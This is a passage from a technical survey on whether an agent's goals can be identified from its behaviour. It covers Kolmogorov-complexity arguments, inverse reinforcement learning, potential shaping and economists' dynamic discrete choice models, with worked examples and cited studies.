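Many rival theories fit any set of data, and scientists usually prefer the simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure how complex a pair is by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the pair. Their argument that simplicity doesn't identify Dan's goals has three steps.

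1. Given any compatible pair, a short instruction ("apply the planner to the reward") produces the policy. The policy is therefore hardly more complex than the simplest compatible pair.
2. Given the policy, another short instruction produces each degenerate pair. For the greedy pair, it says to reward an action if the policy would choose it. The degenerate pairs are therefore also close to the simplest.
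3. The pair that people would consider reasonable is much more complex than that.

The first two steps are proved for programming languages that meet a certain condition. The condition is needed because somebody could design a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the reasonable pair and every other pair takes millions of symbols. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language *c-reasonable* if the conversions in these steps, and the reversal of both signs, never add more than c to the length of the shortest program. In such a language, the degenerate pairs are within c of the minimum complexity, and reversing both signs changes a pair's complexity by at most c. Only intuition determines how small c has to be, and they note that what makes a language reasonable is a long-standing open problem.

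The third step is a conjecture, supported by informal arguments. A reasonable account of a person has to include how strong each bias is in each situation. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what is rational, both between and within cultures, and some change their minds when they hear an argument. Nobody has yet found a simple procedure for inferring goals from behaviour.

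Two of these arguments show that the reasonable pair is complex, but not that it is more complex than other pairs. Dan's behaviour is complex too, and the shortest program that reproduces it might compute it from his goals, habits and lapses. The reasonable pair would then be about as simple as any other. The argument from disagreement is better, because it identifies choices that the behaviour leaves open. But picking one account out of a million equally good ones takes only about 20 bits, far fewer than it takes to describe a human life. The third step may be true, but it remains a conjecture.

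The proved steps also allow simplicity to favour one hypothesis more strongly than the phrase "comparable complexity" suggests. A standard simplicity prior halves a hypothesis's probability for every extra bit needed to describe it, so if reversing the signs adds ten bits, the unreversed Dan is about a thousand times as likely. But another description language could favour the reversed Dan by as much. In most uses of Occam's razor, enough evidence makes the choice of language irrelevant, but it can't here, because all the compatible pairs predict the same behaviour.

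Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't obviously help. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that the first degenerate pair, whose planner ignores its reward, stays near the minimum complexity even if the measure counts running time as well as length. The other two pairs also stay near the minimum if the planner can read the program that computes the reward. Limiting only the reward's complexity favours the first pair, whose reward is always zero, and limiting only the planner's favours the other two. Requiring planner and reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but not a mixture in which Dan ignores his reward when alone and is greedy in company.

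Favouring simpler explanations works better once the observer has restricted what the agent can be like. Liang (2016), in *Inference of Preference Heterogeneity from Choice Data*, studies a person who sometimes errs and whose ranking varies with circumstances that the analyst can't see. The analyst picks the number of rankings k that minimises k + λε, where ε is the number of choices that the best k rankings fail to explain. An extra ranking is worth adding only if it explains more than 1/λ further choices. Liang proves that with enough data this very probably gives the right number, provided that errors are rare and the rankings are few and different enough. An earlier study of milk purchases by 500 Danish households needed five rankings to explain every observation, but the fifth accounted for only eight observations, which Liang's method can treat as noise. The method works because Liang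 assumes that people nearly always choose what they rank highest, which excludes every degenerate Dan except the greedy one.

### The assumptions people share

Dan's friends would probably agree about whether he wants to give up. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that their result applies to people as well as machines, so people who agree must share assumptions they didn't get from observing behaviour. They call these *normative assumptions* because they are about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational.

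It is unclear how many of them a machine would need. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario. In the first, programmers label a few examples of biases and tell the machine that people are at least weakly rational. The machine can then interpret novels and psychology papers, which it could previously treat only as more human behaviour to predict. In the second, preferences and biases are too entangled to separate with a few labels. Armstrong argues that anchoring, the bias in the experiment with social security numbers, is formally very close to a taste and quite unlike hindsight bias. In this scenario, a machine would make large errors as soon as it went beyond the labelled examples, however intelligent it was.

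Sammy Martin, commenting on Armstrong's post, suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of. If both reflect the same preferences but different biases, a difference between them shows that a bias exists. But it doesn't show whether the bias affects what they do or what they approve of. For example, if Dan smokes but approves of a plan that keeps cigarettes out of the house, his smoking may be the result of a bias. Or he may approve of the plan only because it sounds respectable, and smoke because he prefers to.

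The theorem shows only that behaviour can't supply the "normative" assumptions. Other facts might, so the assumptions needn't be value judgements, despite their name. In an example from the appendix to Armstrong and Mindermann's paper, Alice holds a strong hand at poker, Bob has been betting confidently, and she calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have concluded from his manner that she will. If Alice were a program, we could read her code to see whether she based her prediction on the cards or on Bob's manner. That would be an empirical discovery, although it relies on the variables in the code meaning what their names suggest, and the equivalent for a brain is much harder to establish.

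Part of what separates Dan's goals from his mistakes can be investigated empirically, such as how far nicotine withdrawal drives his smoking. But whether he really wants what he resolves to do in the morning or what he craves at night seems a different kind of question, because two people could agree on every fact about his brain and still disagree about it. An interpretivist would add that some of the assumptions are part of the concept of a preference. If having goals requires acting mostly sensibly in pursuit of them, we can rule out, without evidence, that Dan always does the opposite of what he wants.

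### Revealing a mistake with bets

The economists Köszegi and Rabin take a more practical approach in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (2008). They make an assumption about preferences weak enough that almost nobody would dispute it, and use it to infer a person's beliefs from bets. They then compare these beliefs with the true probabilities. If the two differ, they look for a theory of the mistake that also explains the person's behaviour elsewhere, and use that theory to work out what the person wants.

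The main example concerns a fair coin. The experimenter asks a woman for her probability q that the next toss will be tails, then draws a random number r between 0 and 1. If r is below q and the toss is tails, she wins $1 with probability 1 − r. If r is at least q and the toss is heads, she wins $1 with probability r. This is a version of the method used to ask Clara for her probability of rain, and an honest answer is again best.

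Suppose she answers 0.5 before seeing any tosses, 0.55 after six heads in a row, and 0.45 after six tails. These answers cost her money. If she has seen six heads and r is 0.52, she gets the bet on tails, which wins 24 per cent of the time, while the bet on heads would have won 26 per cent. Either she enjoys betting that the coin will change, or she believes the *gambler's fallacy*, that tails is "due" after a run of heads. Köszegi and Rabin consider the first explanation "wacky" and accept the second.

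Knowing what mistake an agent makes can help to identify her preferences. Suppose that after a coin lands heads six times in a row, she would rather get blueberries on tails and huckleberries on heads than the reverse, and that after six tails she has the opposite preference. If she believes in the gambler's fallacy, she expects the streak to end, so she is choosing what she thinks is the better chance of blueberries, which means she likes them more. If she instead has odd tastes about which fruit should go with which side of the coin, her choices don't show which fruit she prefers.

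The same applies to money. Köszegi and Rabin imagine Fiona, who values an amount x at √x but, after a fair coin lands heads six times in a row, gives tails a probability of 0.55. She would then choose a bet paying $10 on heads and $12 on tails over one paying $12 on heads and $10.20 on tails, although the second pays 10 cents more on average. An observer who assumed she knew the odds might think her choices random, but one who allows for the gambler's fallacy can recover her utility function as precisely as that of someone who doesn't commit it.

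The method assumes that she prefers a higher chance of winning, and that a dollar is worth the same to her whether the coin lands heads or tails. Both assumptions are hard to doubt for a coin toss. But Köszegi and Rabin acknowledge that the second fails for an investor betting on a stock market in which she already has money, as it did for Clara at the seaside. The method also doesn't refute Armstrong and Mindermann. A woman who wants to lose money and always acts against her wishes would place exactly the same bets, and the method rules her out by explicit assumption.

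A more serious limitation is that bets can reveal a mistake without revealing its source. Köszegi and Rabin describe a pregnant woman who predicts that she will give birth without anaesthetics, and would choose that now if she could. When the time comes, she asks for them. She may have underestimated the pain, in which case her later choice is the better guide to what is good for her. But the earlier choice is the better guide if she lacked the self-control to carry out her plan. Both explanations account for her wrong prediction, but they imply opposite rankings of the options. Köszegi and Rabin recommend looking for other behaviour that would distinguish the two explanations, as economists do with any rival theories.

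### A model of rationality that is slightly wrong

In practice, researchers usually assume a model of how goals produce behaviour and hope that it is close enough. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) work out which errors in the model are harmless. Assuming the observer has unlimited data, they test whether the inferred reward function has the same best policies as the true one or, by a stricter standard, ranks all policies in the same order.

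The assumption that the agent always acts optimally fails both tests under any error in the model. An observer who assumes this treats the agent's regular mistakes as part of its goal. The popular *Boltzmann model* instead assumes that the agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the action's long-run value and β measures how reliably the agent picks better actions. This model identifies the best policies for any agent that takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often, but it gets the whole ranking right only if it has no error other than a wrong β.

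For example, suppose someone chooses A 60 per cent of the time, B 30 per cent and C 10 per cent. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, A is worth about 0.69 more than B, and B about 1.10 more than C, so B is better than an even toss between A and C. A different β would scale both gaps equally and leave that ranking unchanged. But if the person chooses in proportion to value, the options are worth 6, 3 and 1, and the toss, worth 3.5 on average, is better than B. An observer using the Boltzmann model would then correctly rank A first but wrongly rank B above the toss.

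An observer's mistakes about how the agent weighs the future, or about how its actions affect the environment, are worse. Skalse and Abate prove that under nearly all natural models, either mistake can lead the observer to infer even the best policies wrongly. Suppose the harm that smoking will do Dan next year is 1.5 times as large as tonight's pleasure, but he gives next year only half weight. He smokes, because the discounted harm is only 0.75 times the pleasure. An observer who thinks he gives next year a weight of 0.9 will conclude that the harm is at most about 1.1 times the pleasure. But the proofs require the inferred goals to match the true ones exactly. Skalse and Abate expect that a nearly correct model will usually give nearly correct results, though they leave open how close the model must be.

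The Boltzmann formula can also describe an agent that makes no mistakes. Rawat and Rust explain that econometricians derive the same formula by assuming that the agent always takes the best action, but that which action is best depends partly on passing influences the analyst can't see. If someone chooses B 30 per cent of the time, those choices may be errors, or B may have been the best action on those occasions.

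### Learning goals and biases together

Recent work tries to estimate part of the planner instead of assuming all of it. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) treats the goal as known and infers what a driver fails to notice. The researchers simulated 1,000 drivers with different tendencies to overlook traffic cones, ice and parked cars, and tried to recover these tendencies from 125 journeys per driver. A tendency to ignore cones was easier to identify than a tendency to ignore parked cars. Drivers lost 10 points for hitting a cone and 100 for hitting a parked car. Because they weighed the benefit of noticing each object, the larger penalty meant they usually noticed parked cars despite the bias. A bias that could do great harm may therefore have little effect on behaviour until something prevents the driver from compensating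 for it.

Other mistakes fade as people gain experience. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), an observer watches someone who is still finding out what they like, such as a new user of a film service. If the observer knows only that the person's average loss from not choosing the best option shrinks to zero, the person's behaviour is guaranteed to reveal at most which option is best. The person can settle on thrillers without ever showing how much worse the other genres are. If the person instead comes to follow the Boltzmann model, they keep choosing every genre now and then, and the frequencies reveal each genre's value, given β and a fixed total for the values. A person who keeps making mistakes therefore reveals more of their ranking than one who stops, provided the observer knows what kind of mistakes they are.

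Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, use human data to infer both people's goals and a limitation, how many steps ahead they plan. Standard methods assume people plan indefinitely far ahead. Kim and colleagues let the number of steps vary from moment to moment, but assume each person's goal stays the same. They tested this on 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 overtaking on a simulated motorway. The share of actions the model predicted correctly rose from 55 to 65 per cent in the first task and from 63 to 72 per cent in the second.

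The inferred planning depth also correlated with people's own reports of anxiety and impulsiveness. Those reports come from outside the task, so the correlation is some evidence that the depth reflects something real about the participants. The evidence about their goals is weaker. The inferred reward was consistent with the one the standard method had found, so the better predictions came mainly from the new planner. A model with the signs of both planner and reward reversed would also have predicted every step equally well.

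## Choices over time, and predictions that do not need the preferences

To tell an agent's goals from its mistakes, an observer has to assume something about how the agent decides. The most convenient assumptions are that the agent is rational and that both it and the observer know how likely each result of its actions is. Even then, if the agent's decisions have later consequences, its behaviour may not identify its reward function, because an agent that wants to be somewhere can behave the same way as one that wants to go there.

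### A move to the city

In an invented example, Emil lives in either a village or the city, and decides each month whether to stay or move to the other. This is a small *Markov decision process*. It has states (the two places), actions (staying and moving), probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, a reward for each step, and a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1. The agent chooses the policy with the highest expected value of

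R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …,

where R₀ is the reward now, R₁ the reward one step later, and so on. Emil's discount factor is 0.9, so a reward next month is worth 90 per cent as much to him as the same reward now. Here are two reward functions he might have.

| What Emil does this month | R | R′ |
|---|---|---|
| Stays in the city | 5 | 4 |
| Stays in the village | 4 | 4 |
| Moves from the village to the city | 1 | 10 |
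| Moves from the city to the village | 2 | −8 |

Under R, Emil likes the city slightly more than the village, and moving reduces his reward by 3. Under R′, he likes the two places equally, but he loves arriving in the city and hates leaving it. If he starts in the village, staying there for good is worth 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 under both. Moving to the city for good is worth 1 + 0.9 × 50 = 46 under R and 10 + 0.9 × 40 = 46 under R′. Under both R and R′, he moves to the city and never leaves.

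Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, credit the general rule to a 1999 paper by Andrew Ng and co-authors. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and change the reward for going from s to s′ as follows:

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

This is *potential shaping*. In Emil's case, the potential is 10 for the city and 0 for the village. On reaching s′ the agent gains γΦ(s′), and one step later it loses Φ(s′), which is also γΦ(s′) when discounted back to the moment it reached s′. These terms cancel when we add up the discounted rewards, leaving only −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. The agent can't choose where it starts, so every policy's total changes by the same amount and the best policies stay the best.

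This argument holds for any transition probabilities, but only if the discount factor stays the same. If Emil becomes more impatient and his discount factor falls to 0.5, staying in the village is worth 8 under both reward functions. Moving is worth 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 6 under R and 10 + 0.5 × 8 = 14 under R′, so he stays under R and moves under R′. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that if the agent's actions affect where it goes, then after any change in the discount factor, however small, some reward functions that fit its old behaviour have different best policies.

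### When the odds change

On Saturdays, Emil can stay at home, which is worth 1 to him, or take a mystery coach trip that goes to the coast or the mountains with equal probability. One possible reward function assigns 4 to the coast and 0 to the mountains, and another reverses these values. Under either one, the trip has an expected value of 2, so he takes it, and we can't tell from his choices which reward function he has, however many Saturdays we observe.

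The coach company then decides to go to the coast nine times in ten and tells its customers. If Emil likes the coast, the trip is now worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 to him, and he still ranks it above staying at home. If he likes the mountains, it is worth 0.1 × 4 = 0.4, and he now ranks it below. The observer still can't predict what Emil will do, despite knowing the old and new odds and knowing that Emil knows them. Clara's bets on the weather were ambiguous for a different reason, which was that the observer didn't know her beliefs.

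Skalse and colleagues call this kind of ambiguity *S′-redistribution*. It covers any change to the rewards for reaching different next states that leaves each action's expected reward the same. They prove that if the transition probabilities for an action change at all, its expected reward under the new probabilities could be anything. For example, if the chance of reaching the coast rises from 0.50 to 0.51, payoffs of −98 for the coast and 102 for the mountains average 2 at the old odds and 0 at the new ones. Other payoffs that average 2 at the old odds would give any other value at the new ones. Skalse and Abate show that after any change in the transition probabilities, some of the reward functions that fit are as far from the true one as their measure of distance allows.

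These results concern what an observer can guarantee without assuming anything about the size of the rewards. If we know that each destination is worth between 0 and 4 to Emil, the trip must be worth between 1.96 and 2.04 when the chance of the coast is 0.51. A modest assumption like this is enough for small changes in that chance, but not for the change to nine in ten.

Skalse and colleagues also note that their strong result depends on letting the reward vary with the state the agent reaches. Many researchers let it depend only on the current state and action, which rules out S′-redistribution. But the ambiguity about the coach trip remains if Emil receives his reward one step later, for being at the coast or in the mountains. If the coast has a potential of 4, the mountains −4 and home 0, potential shaping changes the rewards from 4 for the coast and 0 for the mountains to 0 and 4. The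 reward for taking the trip stays the same because, at even odds, the potentials of the two destinations average zero. At odds of nine to one the average is no longer zero, so the two reward functions again disagree about the trip.

### What each kind of data leaves open

Other kinds of data are less ambiguous than an agent's best actions. Skalse and colleagues work out what an observer with unlimited data from one environment could learn from each kind. Some of their results assume the Boltzmann model and an observer who knows how reliable the agent's choices are. They also study people who say which of two stretches of behaviour is better, as people do when helping to train AI systems.

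| What the observer has | What remains open |
|---|---|
| Every optimal action in every state | Any change to the rewards that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Choice frequencies of an agent that follows the Boltzmann model | Potential shaping and S′-redistribution |
| Boltzmann comparisons of complete histories | Potential shaping with equal potentials for all starting states, and rewards for steps the agent can never reach |
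| Boltzmann comparisons of stretches of any length | Rewards for impossible steps only |
| Error-free comparisons of stretches of any length | The scale of the rewards, sometimes much more, and rewards for impossible steps |

Comparisons of short stretches are so informative because they include choices the agent never faces in its environment. Emil has no opportunity to choose between the coast and the mountains, but he can say which day out he liked better. Comparisons with errors reveal more than perfect ones because the error rate shows how far apart the options are in value. Skalse and colleagues point out that this inference depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. Using these comparisons also requires treating what someone says about two days out as evidence of what they would choose.

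Ambiguity in the reward function matters only if it changes the answer to the observer's question. Under the Boltzmann model, many reward functions fit the same choice frequencies, but Skalse and Abate show that they all rank policies in the same order, as long as the environment and discount factor do not change. The optimal actions alone show which policies are best, but usually not how the rest compare.

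### Watching in several environments

If an agent's behaviour in one environment does not determine its reward function, the observer can watch it in another. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study an observer who chooses the environments. Some ambiguity remains after every experiment, because the zero and unit of the rewards are arbitrary, as with a utility function, and any behaviour is consistent with an agent that cares about nothing. Amin and Singh therefore assume that the agent cares about something, and ask the observer to recover its rewards only up to the choice of zero and unit. They prove that an observer who can set the transition probabilities freely needs only a small number of experiments to do this.

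We can see why if the observer sets the odds of the mystery trip. If Emil gets 4 from the coast, 0 from the mountains and 1 from staying at home, he takes the trip whenever the chance of the coast is above one in four. The observer can find this threshold by halving the remaining range with each trial, so ten trials locate it to within a thousandth. The observer then knows that home lies a quarter of the way up from the mountains to the coast, which is all there is to learn about the three rewards apart from their units.

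Observers usually have to use the environments that exist. In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) work out when two environments are enough. As in the Boltzmann model, they assume that choice frequencies reveal differences in value. In a single environment, the observer can pick any number for the value of each state and find a reward function that fits, so there are as many free numbers as states. A second environment with the same rewards gives further equations. For the mystery trip, let x be Emil's reward for the coast and y his reward for the mountains, and fix staying at home at 1. His choices at even odds give 0.5x + 0.5y = 2, and his choices at nine to one in favour of the coast give 0.9x + 0.1y = 3.6, so x = 4 and y = 0.

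The general condition concerns a matrix built from the transition probabilities and discount factors of the two environments, with two columns for each state, one per environment. The observer can recover the rewards up to an added constant exactly when the rank of the matrix (the number of its columns that are independent of each other) is one less than the number of columns. In a simulated grid of 100 squares, Rolland and colleagues recovered the rewards in two ways, first by changing how often a move took the agent somewhere unintended, and then by changing only the discount factor. The second method would distinguish the two Emils who moved to the city, but outside a simulation it needs two people with the same tastes and different patience, or one person whose patience changes while their tastes don't.

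Observing an agent in any number of environments won't fully identify its preferences if the state includes something the agent can't influence, such as the weather or the stock market. Emil may be happier on sunny days wherever he is, but his choices will never show this because he can't make the sun shine. Clara's bets similarly left the comparison between rain and sunshine unidentified.

This gap need not prevent predictions. Rolland and colleagues prove that records from two environments are enough to predict behaviour in a third if and only if observing the agent there would add no information about its rewards. They tested this on a grid where a random wind pushes the agent about. The rewards were never fully identified, but after four environments with different winds, further ones added no information, and the observer could work out the best policy for any other distribution of winds.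 In a model of a firm that invests while its productivity fluctuates, the rank was 552, below the 799 required for identification. Records from two environments, with productivity shocks of size 0.02 and 0.04, were still enough to predict what the firm would do with shocks of 0.6.

Researchers can also save effort by choosing which environment to watch next. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) first cycle through all the environments to estimate the rewards roughly. They then pick the environment that would reveal most about the parts of the reward function that are still uncertain and affect behaviour in at least one environment. In their experiments, this method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than others to learn rewards that transferred equally well. They assume that the rewards are a weighted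 sum of known features and that the demonstrator is optimal apart from a known amount of randomness. The error in their guarantee grows in proportion to how far the demonstrator falls short of this.

### Acting on the rewards that remain

Sometimes an agent can be observed in only one environment. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) write in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that most methods then pick an arbitrary reward function from those that fit the behaviour and treat it as the true one. They propose choosing whatever has the smallest worst-case loss across all the reward functions that fit.

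Suppose an assistant has to book Emil's Saturdays after the odds change to nine to one. It knows that the destinations were worth 2 to him on average and that each is worth between 0 and 4, so the trip is now worth between 0.4 and 3.6, compared with 1 for staying at home. Emil loses at most 0.6 compared with the better choice if the assistant books the trip, and at most 2.6 if it keeps him at home. The robust policy is to book the trip about 81 per cent of the time, which limits his expected loss to about 0.49. An assistant that happened to pick the reward function with 0 for the coast and 4 for the mountains would keep him at home every week.

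Lazzati and Metelli use the worst-case loss to measure how uninformative the data are for a given task. This is more useful than knowing only that the reward functions disagree, because the disagreement may cause very little loss. But the worst-case loss depends on the limits placed on the rewards. If each destination could be worth anything between −100 and 100, the assistant would have almost no guarantee from observing the same Saturdays.

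### The same problem in economics

Economists have a version of this theory called *dynamic discrete choice*. In a well-known 1987 study, John Rust modelled when to replace bus engines. The state is a bus's mileage, the actions are to replace the engine or keep it, and replacing it costs money now but lowers running costs later. Each decision also depends on factors the economist can't see, so there is some probability of replacement at every mileage.

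*Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) summarises proofs by Rust (1994) and by Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar (2002) that choices in such models do not fully determine the agent's payoffs (the economists' word for rewards). This holds even if the economist assumes that the agent is rational, that its discount factor β is known and that the unseen influences follow a known distribution. Suppose there are two actions and 100 levels of mileage. The model has 200 unknown payoffs, one for each action at each level, but the data contain only 100 separate choice probabilities, because the probability of keeping an engine is one minus the probability of replacing it. One payoff per state therefore remains free, just as potential shaping leaves one free number per state.

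The relation between the payoffs that fit is

π_a = A_a π_J + b_a, with A_a = (I − βF_a)(I − βF_J)⁻¹.

Here π_a lists the payoffs of action a in every state, and π_J lists those of a reference action J. F_a contains the probabilities of moving between states under action a, I is the identity matrix, and b_a can be calculated from the data. Given the payoffs of the reference action, we can calculate those of every other action. Economists often set the reference payoffs to zero. Rust instead assumed that replacing an engine costs the same at any mileage and that a new engine costs nothing to run. His model would have fitted the choices equally well without these assumptions.

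### Predictions that do not depend on the payoffs

Economists estimate payoffs mostly to predict what people would do under a different policy. Kalouptsidi and colleagues therefore ask when such a prediction is identified, meaning that all the payoffs that fit the data lead to the same prediction.

Emil's move shows how this can happen. If the city charges newcomers a fee of 7, moving there is worth 46 − 7 = 39 to him under both R and R′. He now stays in the village, where he gets 40, and an observer could predict this without knowing which reward function he has. But suppose the cost of moving quadruples instead. Under R the cost rises from 3 to 12, moving is worth 37, and he stays. Under R′ moving is a gain of 6 over a month in the village. If this quadruples to 24, moving is worth 64, and he moves. The observer can predict the effect of adding a known sum to the cost, but not of raising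 the cost by a percentage, because the observer doesn't know the cost.

The general condition, for changes that treat each action separately, is as follows. Let the new payoffs of action a be H_a π_a + g_a, where g_a is a list of sums fixed in advance and the matrix H_a rescales or rearranges the old payoffs. The new behaviour is identified if and only if

H_a A_a = Ã_a H_J

for every action a other than J, where Ã_a is A_a recalculated with the new transition probabilities. The condition contains no payoffs, so an economist can check it from the transition probabilities alone. It doesn't contain g_a either. Fixed sums therefore never prevent a prediction, and if they are the only change, the two sides are equal.

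The condition works because choices reveal the difference in value between always taking action a and always taking action J. A fixed sum changes this difference by an amount the economist can calculate. If a policy changes the payoffs in some other way, the new difference may depend on the size of the original payoffs, and choices don't reveal that.

Kalouptsidi and colleagues prove that, if only payoffs change, very few kinds of change are safe whatever the transition probabilities. The economist can add fixed sums, multiply all payoffs by the same number, or add the same amount to every payoff. Taking an option away is also safe if the states and transition probabilities stay the same. This is because the models assume that people take every option sometimes, for reasons whose distribution is known, so the frequencies show how the less popular options compare. Ana always took the train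 on wet mornings, so nobody could predict what she would do in a rail strike.

Other common exercises fail the test. Economists sometimes ask how one group would behave with another group's costs, and the answer isn't identified if they replace the payoffs of only some actions. Predictions about changes in the transition probabilities also usually fail, as they did for the mystery trip. Even Rust's prediction of how many engines the company would replace at higher replacement costs can fail. If the increase is a percentage of a cost that varies with mileage, the prediction isn't identified without his extra assumptions.

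Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that the change in welfare is identified when a policy adds or subtracts a fixed sum. They also show that for some other policies, we can predict how people would behave but not how much better off they would be.

### Subsidising a firm

Kalouptsidi and colleagues illustrate their results with a simulated firm that decides in each period whether to be active in a market where demand is high, medium or low. The firm pays 9 to enter the market, receives 10 for its equipment when it leaves (the *scrap value*), and pays a fixed cost of 5.5 in each period it is active. The economist knows the firm's choice probabilities and its profits before fixed costs, but not these three numbers. Economists usually deal with this by setting the scrap value or the fixed cost to zero.

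Either assumption fits the firm's choices perfectly but gives badly wrong costs. With the scrap value set to zero, the estimated entry cost is −0.5, as if somebody paid the firm to enter. With the fixed cost set to zero, the estimated entry cost is 113.5 and the estimated scrap value is 120. Both sets of estimates can be obtained from the true payoffs by potential shaping. With a discount factor of 0.95, assigning a potential of 10 to being in the market changes the entry payoff from −9 to −9 + 0.95 × 10 = 0.5, and a potential of −110 changes it to −113.5.

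The government then considers two subsidies. One pays the firm 0.9 when it enters, and the other covers 10 per cent of its entry cost. Since the true cost is 9, they are the same policy. The table gives the probabilities, in per cent, that the firm enters when demand is low and that it stays when demand is medium.

| | No subsidy | True effect | Predicted with scrap value 0 | Predicted with fixed cost 0 |
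|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enters, subsidy of 0.9 | 73.0 | 80.3 | 80.3 | 80.3 |
| Enters, subsidy of 10 per cent | 73.0 | 80.3 | 72.5 | 99.8 |
| Stays, subsidy of 0.9 | 80.9 | 69.6 | 69.6 | 69.6 |
| Stays, subsidy of 10 per cent | 80.9 | 69.6 | 81.4 | 0.4 |

Both wrong models predict the effect of the fixed subsidy exactly, but not that of the percentage subsidy. In the model that sets the scrap value to zero, the percentage subsidy removes a tenth of an imaginary bonus, so it acts as a small tax. In the model that sets the fixed cost to zero, the firm receives 11.35 each time it enters, so it repeatedly enters and leaves the market to collect the money. For a firm outside the market when demand is low, the percentage subsidy is worth about 5.5, but the two models value it at −0.3 and 89.8, respectively.

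A change in how demand fluctuates is an exception to the rule about transition probabilities. When Kalouptsidi and colleagues made high, medium and low demand equally likely in every period, both wrong models correctly predicted that the firm would enter 87 per cent of the time. The firm can't influence demand, and the economist knows how demand affects its profits, so the economist can make this prediction without knowing the firm's costs.

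### Taxing fertiliser

The same thing happens with real data. Kalouptsidi and colleagues studied whether the owners of American fields planted crops between 2008 and 2013. Owners rarely changed how they used a field. A field with crops had about an 85 per cent chance of having them again the next year, while a field that had gone two years without crops had only a 1.6 per cent chance of being planted the next year. To explain this, the model includes costs of switching between uses, but choices alone don't identify these costs.

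An earlier study by Scott, one of the three economists, assumed that leaving a field without crops involves no such cost. Kalouptsidi and colleagues compared this with a model that does not need the assumption, because it uses the sale prices of fields to measure their value to the owner. The new data led them to reject Scott's assumption, although the price model itself assumes that land sells for what it is worth to the people who farm it.

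The first question was how much land farmers would plant in the long run if crops became more profitable. Both models gave an elasticity of 0.57, so a 10 per cent rise in returns increases cropland by nearly 6 per cent. The two estimates had to match, because this change affects only the part of the payoffs that can be identified from choices.

The other policy resembled a tax on fertiliser. Leaving a field fallow for a year lets the soil recover, so the farmer needs less fertiliser afterwards. Kalouptsidi and colleagues represented the tax by adding a tenth of the saving from a fallow year to the cost of replanting a field that had just grown crops. In the model based on land prices, planting costs $1,229 an acre straight after crops and $1,119 after a year's rest, a saving of $110. Under Scott's assumption, the costs are $722 and $2,584, so resting the land appears to make planting far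 more expensive, which makes the saving negative and turns the tax into a subsidy.

The model with Scott's assumption therefore predicts that a fertiliser tax would increase cropland, while the model based on land prices predicts a decrease half as large. The paper's text gives the increase as 32 per cent, though a note to the results could be read as 0.32 per cent. The two predictions have opposite signs on either reading. The confidence intervals around the estimated costs are wide, so the comparison is better evidence that the prediction depends on the assumption than that a fertiliser tax would reduce cropland.

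### The discount factor

All these predictions take the discount factor as known, but Rust, and Magnac and Thesmar, also showed that choices alone don't identify it. Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu (2026), in *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function*, report that most studies fix it between 0.9 and 0.99, while studies that estimate it often find lower values. As Emil's move showed, two reward functions that agree at one discount factor can disagree at another, so an economist who fixes the wrong discount factor may get even an "identified" prediction wrong.

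Hao and colleagues narrow down the possible discount factors with assumptions that economists often make about the shape of the payoffs, such as that a crop pays more when market conditions are better. Each assumption rules out any discount factor for which no payoffs of that shape would fit the choices. They applied this method to fields in Story County, Iowa, from 2012 to 2023. For farmers who plant corn after corn about 40 per cent of the time, the assumption about market conditions alone placed the annual discount factor between 0.681 and 0.848. This range excludes every value that most studies would have assumed, though it doesn't settle how patient the farmers are.

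## Ranking actions in an environment where the agent has not been observed

Emil's choices were not enough to identify his rewards, so an observer who knew the new odds of the coach trip still couldn't predict whether he would take it. Even an observer who knows exactly what an agent wants may be unable to predict its ranking in a changed environment, because the ranking also depends on what the agent expects its actions to do there, and its past behaviour may never have revealed those expectations.

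Bellot and colleagues work out how well an observer can predict an agent in an environment where it has not been observed. They assume that the agent has a world model and takes the action with the highest expected utility according to it, and that the observer sees how much utility each action produces. They also assume that the agent's beliefs about the effects of its actions are correct in the setting where the observer watched it. They call this last assumption *grounding* and think it may be reasonable for an AI system trained by reinforcement learning in that setting.

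### Causal models and interventions

A *structural causal model* gives each variable a rule that computes its value from other variables and hidden factors. In a model of a hospital, a patient's constitution might determine their blood pressure, while constitution, blood pressure and treatment determine whether they recover. An *intervention* replaces one rule with a fixed value and leaves the other rules unchanged. If every patient takes a drug that sets blood pressure to a certain level, constitution no longer affects blood pressure but still affects recovery. A *shift* is any change in the rules, and an intervention is the simplest kind.

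Patients who already have the blood pressure that the drug produces may differ in constitution from other patients, so their response to a treatment may be a poor guide to how the others would respond once the drug had brought them to the same level. The *causal hierarchy theorem*, which Elias Bareinboim and co-authors set out in 2022, covers problems of this kind. Causal questions come at three levels: which things tend to occur together, what would happen if somebody set a variable, and what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Data from one level are generally not enough to answer questions at a higher one. The observer in the hospital has seen the effects of setting the treatment, but has only seen blood pressure vary on its own.

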